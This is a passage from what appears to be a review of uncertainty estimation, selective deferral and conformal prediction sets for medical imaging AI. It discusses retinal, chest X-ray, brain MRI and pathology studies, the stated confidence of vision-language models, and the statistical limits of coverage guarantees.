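The ambiguity scores were also poor at picking out the findings labelled "uncertain" in this dataset. Almost all methods scored between 0.58 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Training a network specifically for such cases may not be enough either. *AdURA-Net* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that learned to abstain on ambiguous cases. Of its confident predictions, 95.3% were correct, but it recognised only 46.8% of the uncertain cases. A hospital that used the split to decide which patients need a repeat scan and which need a radiologist would be relying on a distinction that current scores make poorly.

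### Dropout and ensembles against softmax confidence

The retinal study by Leibig and colleagues did much to make the case for dropout in medicine. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and photographs can reveal it before sight fails. Leibig and colleagues trained networks on 35,126 photographs from a competition on the website Kaggle, then tested them on another 53,576 and on Messidor, a separate public set of 1,200 images. One network detected any retinopathy and another detected moderate or worse disease. For comparison, the researchers applied the same dropout procedure to a network that had done well in the competition and that combined photographs of both eyes.

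The results below are AUROCs for separating diseased from healthy eyes among the photographs that the AI kept.

| Test set and task | Network | Nothing deferred | 20% deferred | 30% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, any disease | Their own | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, any disease | Competition | 0.911 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| Kaggle, moderate or worse | Their own | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
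| Kaggle, moderate or worse | Competition | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, any disease | Their own | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate or worse | Their own | 0.955 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Deferring the most uncertain cases helped every time. In detecting any disease on the Kaggle images, the network's accuracy was about 87% if it deferred a fifth of the photographs at random and at least 90% if it deferred the fifth with the highest dropout spread. In several settings, the network met the British screening standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity after deferring no more than 20% of cases.

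In the same table, the competition network scored 0.947 on moderate disease without deferring any photographs. The researchers' own network reached the same score after deferring one in five to clinicians, so a better classifier helped as much as deferral did. *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI* used Monte Carlo dropout to withhold 19.2% of 2,303 images. Before withholding any, its model was also less accurate than an ordinary network, at 79.3% compared with 82.9% for ResNet-50.

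Leibig and colleagues reported that using the softmax output to choose which photographs to defer did not give consistent improvements. This mattered to other researchers because it implied that softmax, which needs no extra computation, was not good enough. Other early studies supported dropout but did not always compare it with softmax. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, a systematic review, describes one on retinal scans in which dropout outputs varied more for false alarms than for correctly detected disease. By 2022, Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method in the 30 studies that Loftus and colleagues reviewed, although they found no consensus on which method was best.

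Baur and colleagues ran a broader benchmark, comparing 13 methods on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings. For every method, they trained five copies each of two small networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Most methods scored between 0.70 and 0.75 at separating right predictions from wrong ones. When they removed the most uncertain predictions in steps of 5%, accuracy on the rest, averaged over all the steps, was between 0.82 and 0.84 for most methods.

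Deep and shallow ensembles were near the top on both measures, but the gap was small. Temperature scaling is the closest substitute for plain softmax in this benchmark, as it leaves the order of predictions unchanged for a yes-or-no finding. Baur and colleagues did not list it among the methods that fell behind. The ensembles' small lead may be partly an artefact, because the benchmark shows only each method's best result from total entropy, expected entropy and mutual information. Methods with repeated runs have three different scores, but a single-run method has only one useful score, because its mutual information is always zero and its expected entropy equals its total entropy.

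By contrast, the methods' scores for finding the altered X-rays ranged from 0.55 to 0.99, and methods that used repeated runs generally beat those that used one. The ensembles exceeded 0.9 with both types of network. The evidence for using an ensemble is therefore much stronger when a hospital expects damaged or unusual images than when it wants to find errors on ordinary ones.

Ensembles may also improve the predicted probabilities. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a newer chest X-ray benchmark, reports better calibration for its combined models than for single networks. In the study by Baur and colleagues, nearly all methods had a calibration error below 0.04, whether or not they used repeated runs. The exception was the evidential network, with an error of about 0.4. Its probabilities would be dangerous to use in Chow's rule, even though the ResNet version was very good at detecting altered images.

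### When deferral appears to make the AI worse

The intensive care study by Lechuga López and colleagues is the most discouraging of the recent results for entropy. As the previous section described, their main model had a lower AUROC when it could withhold uncertain predictions than when it had to make every prediction. AUROC also fell for most of the alternatives they tried. It dropped from 0.681 to 0.625 for a model that used only patient records, from 0.654 to 0.643 for one that used only X-rays, and from 0.726 to 0.677 and from 0.707 to 0.661 for two other designs that combined both sources. Of eight versions, only the one that gave rare conditions more weight in training improved. All eight used entropy from ordinary outputs, so the study doesn't show whether dropout or an ensemble would have done better.

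Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration within classes, which they measured by calculating the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for patients with and without each condition. The main model's overall calibration error averaged 2.1 percentage points over the 25 conditions, but the error was 49.2 points among patients with the condition and 8.9 points among those without it. Conditions with a large error among the patients who had them also tended to have the worst results after deferral.

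However, a perfectly calibrated AI can produce the same pattern. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The AI gives 300 patients a probability of 13.3%, and 40 of them are ill. It gives the other 700 a probability of 1.4%, and 10 of them are ill. Both probabilities are right, so the overall calibration error is zero. But the AI classifies everyone as healthy, so it is wrong about all 50 ill patients, with an average confidence of 89%. Its calibration error is therefore 89 points among the ill and about 5 among the healthy. For a group of upper respiratory diseases, one of the rarer conditions in the study, these errors were 92 and 6 points, and the overall error was 0.7.

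If this AI defers the 300 patients with the higher entropy, the error rate on the rest falls from 5% to 1.4%, and clinicians receive 40 of the 50 ill patients, as a hospital would want. But the AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.50, because the remaining 700 patients all have the same probability and the AI can't rank the ill above the healthy. Lechuga López and colleagues note that AUROC collapses at extreme thresholds, when hardly any patients with the condition remain, but they also saw it stall or decline at moderate thresholds. Their results show that the AI often distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones less well after deferral, but they don't show that entropy sends clinicians the wrong patients.

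The choice of measure could therefore explain part of the contrast with more favourable studies. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, which used molecular data from breast cancers, also deferred the cases with the highest entropy and measured accuracy. Accuracy rose from 78.7% with no deferral to 88.6% when the model kept 70% of cases and 93.9% when it kept half.

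### Withholding one finding at a time

An AI that checks a chest X-ray for several diseases can abstain on a doubtful finding and still report the others. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes such a system. The work appears to have begun as a preprint, *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025). For each finding, the system computes the entropy of a network's yes-or-no probability and abstains if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold from a quantile of the entropy scores, such as the value that 30% of cases exceed, either for all findings together or for each one separately. Across three public datasets, the entropy rule gave a higher average AUROC than a rule that used confidence intervals.

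A revised manuscript, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), gives results for four findings on 11,212 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. When the AI kept 70% of its predictions, balanced accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.09. Yesil reports a gain of 0.07 to 0.09, or a 25% to 36% cut in balanced error. The manuscript's smallest gain is little more than half of Yesil's, so the "up to a third" in Yesil's summary is best read as the better end of the range. In both accounts, accuracy improved for all four findings.

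An AI that keeps 70% of its predictions can spare radiologists far fewer than 70% of the X-rays. Suppose it withholds 30% of its predictions on each of four findings. If doubtful findings occur independently, only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24% of X-rays have no withheld finding, and a radiologist would have to open the other 76%. If the doubtful findings always fell on the same X-rays, a radiologist would have to open only 30%. The true figure lies somewhere between, and it determines whether the system saves much reading time or only narrows what the radiologist has to look for.

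### Why rankings change between datasets

Some methods are good at one task and bad at another. In the benchmark by Baur and colleagues, SWAG with a ResNet scored above 0.9 at finding altered X-rays, but it was clearly below most methods at finding wrong predictions and close to chance (0.52) at finding labels marked uncertain. It would therefore rank near the top on a dataset full of damaged images but near the bottom on one full of borderline findings. The network also matters, since SWAG with a transformer was not among the best methods at finding altered X-rays.

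The same method can give very different results on the same kind of image. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested an ensemble on images of the digestive tract. When the images were randomly divided into training and test sets, the ensemble made no mistakes on the 25% of cases it was most confident about. When the test images differed in resolution from the training images, accuracy on the most confident 25% was 85.2%. Most of the benefit came from recognising healthy tissue, as specificity among these cases was 98.5% but sensitivity was only 61.1%.

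Uncertainty methods are hard to compare on accurate classifiers, because there are few errors to catch. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, the model made 34 errors on 1,000 images. Its rule withheld 18 predictions, of which a high proportion, 12, were wrong. But the rule caught just 12 of the 34 errors, or 35%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 52%. Another method that caught 16 would look a third better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

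Jaeger and colleagues found that dropout did better on everyday photographs partly because it made the network more accurate. The same problem could affect comparisons on medical images. The size of the accuracy gain depends on the network and on how much data it was trained on.

No method has beaten softmax confidence on every medical dataset. Deep ensembles come closest, with a modest advantage on ordinary images and a larger one on altered images, but they take the most computation to train. Some newer methods keep the ensemble and try to make better use of its outputs. *DEGRE* trains a small additional network to predict errors from the ensemble's average confidence and the disagreement among its members. On 12 sets of medical images, it reports an AURC that was on average 68.2% lower than for a standard ensemble. That figure comes from the method's own developers, and a large percentage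 reduction can be small in absolute terms if the AURC was already tiny. A hospital with a few thousand stored cases could check such a claim by running softmax confidence and the more computationally demanding method on the same images, then counting the errors that each leaves with the AI at the coverage the hospital plans to use.

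## Confidence from language and vision-language models

The methods described so far assume the AI gives a probability for every diagnosis on a fixed list. A language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates probabilities only for the next token. A vision-language model does the same but also accepts images. Neither directly gives the probability that a patient has a disease, so researchers have to get an uncertainty score some other way.

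### Four scores for a written answer

Token probabilities are the closest equivalent to a softmax output. Suppose a model has to name the diagnosis on a chest scan. It gives "pulmonary" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, then gives "embolism" 0.7 and "oedema" 0.3 as the next. The answer "pulmonary embolism" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. But the model might also have written "PE", which means the same thing. If "PE" has a probability of 0.2, the total for pulmonary embolism is 0.62. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. An answer of 50 tokens that each have a probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of only 0.08.

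Engineers can reduce these problems by listing the possible answers, calculating the probability the model gives each one, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This works less well if the model writes out its reasoning first, because it may then give nearly all the probability to the answer that follows from that reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes next to its answer, such as "90 out of 100". It is easy to get from any chatbot, but it is generated text like the rest of the answer and may not match how often the model is right.

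Another option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers agree. Suppose ten runs give "pulmonary embolism" four times, "blood clot in the lung" three times and "pneumonia" three times. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 1.57 bits. A pulmonary embolism is usually a blood clot in the lung, so grouping the answers by meaning gives seven for embolism and three for pneumonia, which lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits. A second language model can do the grouping. As with test-time augmentation, agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

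A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal states, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Engineers train it on cases with known answers to predict either the diagnosis or whether the language model is right.

| Score | Access needed | Computation per case | Labelled cases needed to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's token probabilities | One run, or a short calculation for each listed answer | None |
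| Stated confidence | The written answer | One run | None |
| Agreement among answers | The written answers | Several runs, plus the grouping | None |
| Probe | The model's internal states | One run, plus a very small classifier | Yes |

A hospital needs labelled cases to test any of these scores and choose a threshold. It often can't use a probe with a commercial model, because the vendor doesn't give access to the model's internal states.

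Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi compared nine scores on five vision-language models and three sets of questions about medical images. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reported that probes and token-based scores often allowed safer automation than stated confidence did, but that the results depended heavily on the model and the type of question.

### Why stated confidence failed on brain scans

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested eight openly available models on single brain MRI slices and found that no confidence threshold met a 5% error limit for glioma patients. They used 1,206 slices from 150 patients, 70% of which showed a tumour or treatment-related change, and 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers. Each model answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

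With a looser error limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the patients' slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. Many answers had the same stated confidence, often 90, so a threshold had to accept or defer hundreds of them together.

Gemma's confidence mostly depended on which answer it gave. Across patients and volunteers combined, its average confidence was 0.97 when it reported a tumour and 0.905 when it reported no tumour, whether it was right or wrong. Under a 20% error limit, accepting all of its "tumour" answers regardless of confidence kept 51.9% of the patients' slices, compared with 48.3% for the best confidence threshold.

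A score like this can be higher for correct answers in one group of people and higher for wrong answers in another. "Tumour" is usually the right answer among glioma patients but always wrong among healthy volunteers. Higher confidence from Gemma therefore went with correct answers in the patients and wrong ones in the volunteers. The relationship between confidence and correctness differed in direction between the two groups for all eight models, though for some it was close to zero. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also calculated that if 10% of slices contained a lesion instead of 70%, the share of Gemma's "tumour" answers that were wrong would rise from 17% to 81%.

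Testing only on the healthy volunteers would be even more misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% error limit on them without deferring any slices, but it found only 4% of the lesions in the patients.

Confidence also barely reflected the difficulty of small lesions. The largest model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, was nearly twice as sensitive to the largest lesions as to the smallest, but its average confidence was 0.96 for the largest and 0.95 for the smallest.

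Some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable, because the models saw a single slice from one type of scan, while Sabbaghziarani and colleagues took their reference standard from lesion outlines that annotators had drawn using several types. But when the researchers tested four models on only large lesions and on lesion-free slices well away from any outline, still no threshold met the 5% limit.

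### RadLE 2.0

The eight models in the brain MRI study are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which might judge their own answers better. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has tested those larger models on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of difficult cases. The first version measured accuracy on 50 cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy of 83% for radiologists, 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees. The previous best model had scored 30%.

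RadLE 2.0 (2026) is a 200-case benchmark in which each answer is either a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models scored 758.

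Because of this rule, the most accurate model does not necessarily score highest. Three hypothetical models, which always either answer with full confidence or say "I don't know", illustrate this.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy on all 200 cases | Share of its answers that are right | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 55% | 200 |
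| Skips 80 cases | 90 | 30 | 80 | 45% | 75% | 600 |
| Skips 130 cases | 62 | 8 | 130 | 31% | 89% | 540 |

The model that answers everything is the most accurate, but it loses 900 points for its wrong answers. The model that skips 80 cases scores the most points. The model that skips 130 gives the most reliable answers, but a hospital would have to find radiologists for those 130 cases.

In the real test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the most points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a handover index, which combines how reliable a model's answers are when it answers alone, the share of cases it answers, and how well it passes on uncertain ones. A hospital choosing a model would therefore first have to decide whether it wants a second opinion on every scan or a system that decides some cases alone.

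The lab also found that several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models trained specifically for medicine gave an answer in nearly every case, and were often wrong with high confidence.

Even so, the scoring rule is lenient by medical standards. At full confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, so it beats "I don't know" despite a 40% chance of a wrong diagnosis. If gains and losses also match at the lower confidence levels, the best strategy is to claim full confidence whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A high score would then require a model to separate answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong, but not to distinguish a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance, as a hospital that wants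 an error rate of 5% would need it to do.

The radiologists took the RadLE 2.0 test as a comparison group and did not work with the models, so the test doesn't measure how a doctor would use the models' stated confidence.

### Training a model to give probabilities for decisions

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, tried to fix the problem by changing what the model outputs. They trained two versions of the same medical vision-language model on the same images. One version wrote its answers as text. The other had an added layer that scored each answer on a supplied list, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. To compare the two, Tang and Chen reconstructed probabilities for the text version from how likely it was to write each answer on the list.

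The test covered 15 datasets and four kinds of task: classification, detecting findings on chest X-rays, counting blood cells, and estimating continuous measurements such as how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. On three of the four, the new version cut reliability error, a measure of miscalibration, by a factor of 9 to 126. The exception was counting, where the text version also made smaller errors on average (2.14 cells against 2.52).

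The new version was about as accurate as the old one. In classification, for example, its balanced accuracy was 0.689, compared with 0.647. But it had an extra layer and was trained on more labels per image, so the comparison can't show that the output format alone improved calibration. The exact factors are also uncertain because each task had at most 200 test cases.

The method requires access to the model's weights. It also needs a list of possible answers, so it would not give a confidence for a radiology report written in free text. As with temperature scaling, better calibration does not necessarily improve the ranking of cases for deferral.

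### Handing over a case with an analysis

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) compares stated confidence with a probe, then tests a method called guided deferral. A language model checks written reports of spinal MRI scans for three types of narrowing at six levels of the lower spine. When it defers a case, the clinician also receives its prediction and its main reasons for and against the disorder.

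The model outputs a probability that the disorder is present, and a probe estimates the same probability from the model's internal states. A deferral rule sends clinicians the predictions with probabilities closest to 0.5. Strong and colleagues tested the rule on 540 predictions and measured the accuracy of those it did not defer, averaged over all deferral rates.

| Language model | Score used | Average accuracy after deferral | Calibration error |
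|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | Stated probability | 0.897 | 0.26 |
| Before extra training | Probe | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| After extra training | Stated probability | 0.988 | 0.27 |
| After extra training | Probe | 0.997 | 0.01 |

These accuracies look better than they are because about 95% of the labels were negative. A system that always answered "no disorder" and deferred at random would have an average accuracy of about 0.95, and the original model's stated probability did worse. Extra training on a larger model's answers that matched the experts' labels closed most of the accuracy gap with the probe but did not improve the calibration of the stated probability.

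Strong and colleagues then gave the 30 cases with the most uncertain predictions to 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders. The participants first judged each case without help. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its analysis and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with the analysis, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong.

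But the pilot can't show how much the analysis itself helped. Participants saw it only when they disagreed with the model, so they also learned that one of the two answers had to be wrong, and they got a second chance at the case. A comparison group told only about the disagreement would have separated these effects. The procedure also could not correct cases where the participant and the model made the same mistake.

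AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which readers interpreted chest images with a language model's suggestions. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This is a risk for guided deferral because the clinician receives the model's argument on the cases where the model is least reliable.

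### Asking for more information before deferring

Sometimes a model is uncertain only because it lacks a fact that the patient could supply. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether language models can correctly choose whether to diagnose, ask for one more piece of information or hand over the case. They showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the information about each of 50 synthetic patients, for a total of 200 test situations. The models were not told how much was missing.

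The three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra, disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 situations. When they already had all the information, Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%.

Yang and Wu then tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 situations, they compared the item it requested with one drawn at random from the same patient's missing information. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of situations after receiving the requested item and in 57.1% after receiving a random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Its diagnoses were no more accurate, with 64.8% correct after requested items and 66.7% after random ones. Its questions may therefore have led it to make a diagnosis more often without improving its accuracy.

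The researchers also compared this system with one in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain.

| Final outcome in 200 situations | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The option to ask removed 27 correct diagnoses and only two wrong ones. The test's design may explain part of this loss. In 25 situations, Qwen asked when there was no more information to reveal, and the rules counted these as undecided instead of letting it reconsider. The study involved no clinicians and had no reference standard for when asking or deferring was the right choice.

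BODHI, a prompting method from an MIT-led team, encourages models to ask questions and requires no retraining. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes its two steps. The model first estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information and drafts one or two questions. It then writes a reply that depends on its confidence and the complexity of the case. High confidence in a simple case leads to "proceed and monitor", while low confidence in a complex one leads to a recommendation to involve a human expert.

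The team tested BODHI on 200 difficult scenarios from HealthBench Hard, a benchmark of medical conversations. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of replies that included a request for more context rose from 7.8% to 97.3%, and the overall quality score rose from 2.5% to 19.1%. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from zero to 73.5%, but the quality score reached only 2.2%. Communication scores fell by about 12 percentage points for both models, which the team regards as an expected trade-off for more cautious replies.

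A model that asks questions in 97% of cases has become more cautious, but whether it asks a question barely distinguishes one case from another. The questions could still be useful if nearly all the scenarios lacked important information. For deferral, a hospital would need to know whether the model recommends a human expert more often when its own answer is wrong, which a rise in the number of questions can't show. BODHI also relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, the kind of signal that failed on the brain scans. The team plans to test BODHI with clinicians in the Beth Israel Lahey Health system in the United States.

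## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee, and what clinicians do with them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds a guarantee about how often the AI will be wrong. Uncertainty scores alone don't provide this guarantee, whether they come from a softmax, an ensemble or a language model. Conformal prediction gives a list of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set, instead of a single diagnosis. The hospital chooses the set coverage in advance, which is the share of these sets that should contain the true diagnosis.

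### Building a prediction set

The version that gets most attention, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some labelled cases that the model has not seen. Researchers call them calibration cases, although the method works whether or not the model's probabilities are calibrated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, describe three steps:

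1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. The result, the nonconformity score, is high when the model gave the truth a low probability.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Add 1 to the number of cases, multiply by the target set coverage and round up. The score at that position is the cutoff.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the cutoff.

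With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.72, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new patient's true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet, among the 99 calibration scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, that score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions (ignoring ties). The set misses the true diagnosis only if its score lands in the top ten positions, so the chance of a miss is 10%.

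The coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on the order they are listed in. This holds when they are all drawn at random from the same patient population. A new scanner or a different hospital can violate this assumption.

The coverage guarantee doesn't require an accurate model. Even a model that produced random probabilities would reach 90% coverage, because its cutoff would be so high that most diagnoses entered most sets. A better model produces smaller sets. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that raising the coverage target makes the sets larger, since the method has to include more options to reach it.

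### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% is an average over patients, so the sets can reach it while failing completely on a rare disease. If a disease makes up 2% of cases and no set includes it for patients who have it, the sets need to be right for about 92% of the other patients to reach 90% overall. This could easily happen with a network that saw few examples of the disease in training. If the network gives the disease a probability of only 0.15 whenever a patient has it, the score is 0.85, which is above the cutoff of 0.72, so the set leaves the disease out. A doctor who treated diseases outside the set as ruled out would miss every patient with this one.

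The 95% is an average over many prediction sets, but it is also easy to mistake for a statement about one patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* says that a set containing diseases B and D at 95% confidence means the patient has one of the two with 95% probability. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the guarantee likewise conditions on the individual patient. But when there are only two possible diagnoses, a set that lists both is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so neither has a 95% chance of being right.

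Hospitals usually calibrate once and keep the cutoff for all later patients, which creates another risk. The coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration cases a hospital might have drawn, so the cases it did draw may give a poor cutoff. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, using a model that sorted images of colon tissue into nine types. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the calibration with many different small sets of cases. With 10 cases each time, coverage averaged above 90%, as guaranteed, but 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85%. This shortfall disappeared only with 200 cases.

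A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With 10 cases, the cutoff's position is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the cutoff is the largest score. True coverage falls below 85% when all ten scores lie in the lowest 85% of scores for patients in general, and the chance of that is 0.85^10, or about 20%. With the 99 cases of the worked example, the chance is still about 6%.

Kladny and colleagues point out that their criticism does not generally apply to some related methods, such as risk-controlling prediction sets. Those methods also limit the chance of an unlucky calibration.

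### Separate cutoffs for each disease or group

The usual way to fix poor coverage of a rare disease is to calibrate each diagnosis separately. The cutoff for disease D is set using only calibration patients who have D. With a 90% target, the guarantee is then that on average 90% of patients with D get a set that includes it. Statisticians call this class-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction.

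It makes the sets larger. If the network tends to give D low probabilities, the cutoff for D might be 0.97 instead of 0.72, so D enters the set of every patient for whom the network gives it a probability of at least 0.03. The patient in the table would get A, B and D. Many patients without D will have it in their sets, because the network can't distinguish them from patients who have it.

It also needs more data, because each diagnosis must have a minimum number of calibration cases. If the position in step 2 exceeds the number of cases for a diagnosis, the only safe course is to include that diagnosis in every set.

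| Target set coverage | Minimum cases of the disease | Patients needed to find them, if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 450 |
| 95% | 19 | 950 |
| 99% | 99 | 4,950 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 49,950 |

At the minimum, a single unusual patient sets the cutoff, so a hospital would want several times as many.

The same procedure works for groups of patients, such as men and women or people with different skin colours. A hospital that wants the guarantee for each diagnosis within each group needs a separate cutoff for every combination, so four diagnoses and five groups require 20 cutoffs, each with its own calibration cases. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* used about 500 calibration cases to study skin lesions across demographic groups, with a guarantee over all patients together. Comparing the sets between groups can reveal that a model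 works less well for one group, but a shared cutoff doesn't guarantee coverage within any particular group.

A limit that covers only serious mistakes runs into the same shortage. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that targets severe errors and checks whether the data support the claimed limit. The method certified an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 and for ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images, but could not certify 1% in any of the three imaging settings. Certifying 1% would have required more severe cases than were available, even with no errors. For a single claim with 95% confidence, a 5% limit requires 59 severe cases with no errors, and a 1% limit requires 299. Checking several claims at once raises both numbers.

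### Turning sets into a deferral rule

Prediction sets can be used to decide which cases to defer. The AI decides a case when the set contains exactly one diagnosis, and a clinician decides it when the set contains several or none.

With two possible diagnoses and a shared cutoff, conformal prediction amounts to an ordinary confidence threshold. At a cutoff of 0.72, both diagnoses enter the set whenever the higher probability is 0.72 or less, so the AI decides only the cases where its confidence is above 0.72. Conformal prediction sets the threshold but doesn't change how the cases are ranked. If the uncertainty score ranks errors badly, the method can keep its guarantee only by sending more cases to clinicians. Separate cutoffs for the two diagnoses give two thresholds, and the AI defers the cases that fall between them. Chow's rule works in much the same way, but it sets the thresholds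 from penalties rather than error targets.

Empty sets are harder to interpret. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) describe them as typical of cases very unlike the training data. But with the score in the worked example, ambiguity between diagnoses can also produce an empty set. A patient with probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23 gets one at a cutoff of 0.72, because no diagnosis reaches the 0.28 needed for inclusion.

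The guarantee also doesn't limit selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases the AI decides. When there are only two possible diagnoses, a set that lists both can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other cases. If 5% of all sets miss the truth and 40% of patients get a set of two, the error rate among the remaining 60% is 5/60, or 8.3%. A hospital that read "95% confidence" as "the AI is wrong on 5% of the cases it decides" would underestimate the AI's error rate on those cases.

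When a model can't give a single answer on whether a patient's advanced lung cancer will respond to treatment, the clinician may need more information to decide. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* recommends closer monitoring or more tests in these cases.

### Prostate biopsies

Olsson and colleagues gave an early demonstration on a large medical dataset of biopsies from a Swedish prostate cancer screening trial. They used 6,951 biopsies to train the AI and 837 to calibrate it, with separate cutoffs for benign tissue and cancer. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the AI alone made 14 errors, including ten missed cancers. With prediction sets at 99.9% confidence, it made one error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist.

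The calibration set is too small to support the claimed 99.9% coverage. That level requires 999 calibration biopsies in each class, and the set had 471 benign ones and 366 with cancer. By the standard formula, samples of this size can guarantee at most about 99.8% coverage for benign tissue and 99.7% for cancer. The one error was a missed cancer among 354, a rate of 0.28%, which is consistent with the 99.7% limit, although a single error is weak evidence.

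The researchers then tested the system on 179 biopsies with rare tissue patterns, such as benign growths that resemble cancer. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 143 biopsies (80%) for a pathologist to read. It decided only the other 36, so the three errors amount to a selective risk of 8%. All 33 of its correct decisions were cancers, so it cleared none of the benign biopsies in this group.

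Olsson and colleagues also simulated handing the unreliable cases to pathologists, and reported that the area under the curve for detecting cancer rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. No pathologist read the flagged biopsies for this result, and the simulation assumes expert accuracy on them.

### Lung cancer slides

Zhang and colleagues' system, TRUECAM, distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on microscope slides. It combines conformal prediction with a network designed so that its uncertainty reflects how far a new image lies from the training images. It also discards the parts of each slide that do not help distinguish the two cancers. The researchers calibrated it on 100 patients and tested it on 89. At a 95% target, it abstained on about 15 patients and made fewer than 4 errors, compared with 14 for an ordinary network that decided every case.

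Roughly half of that fall came from a better classifier and the other half from handing 15 patients to a pathologist. The ordinary network was right for 84.3% of patients and the redesigned one for 87.5%, and discarding ambiguous parts of the slides raised accuracy by almost another 3%. For 89 patients, that is about 14, 11 and 9 errors before any abstention.

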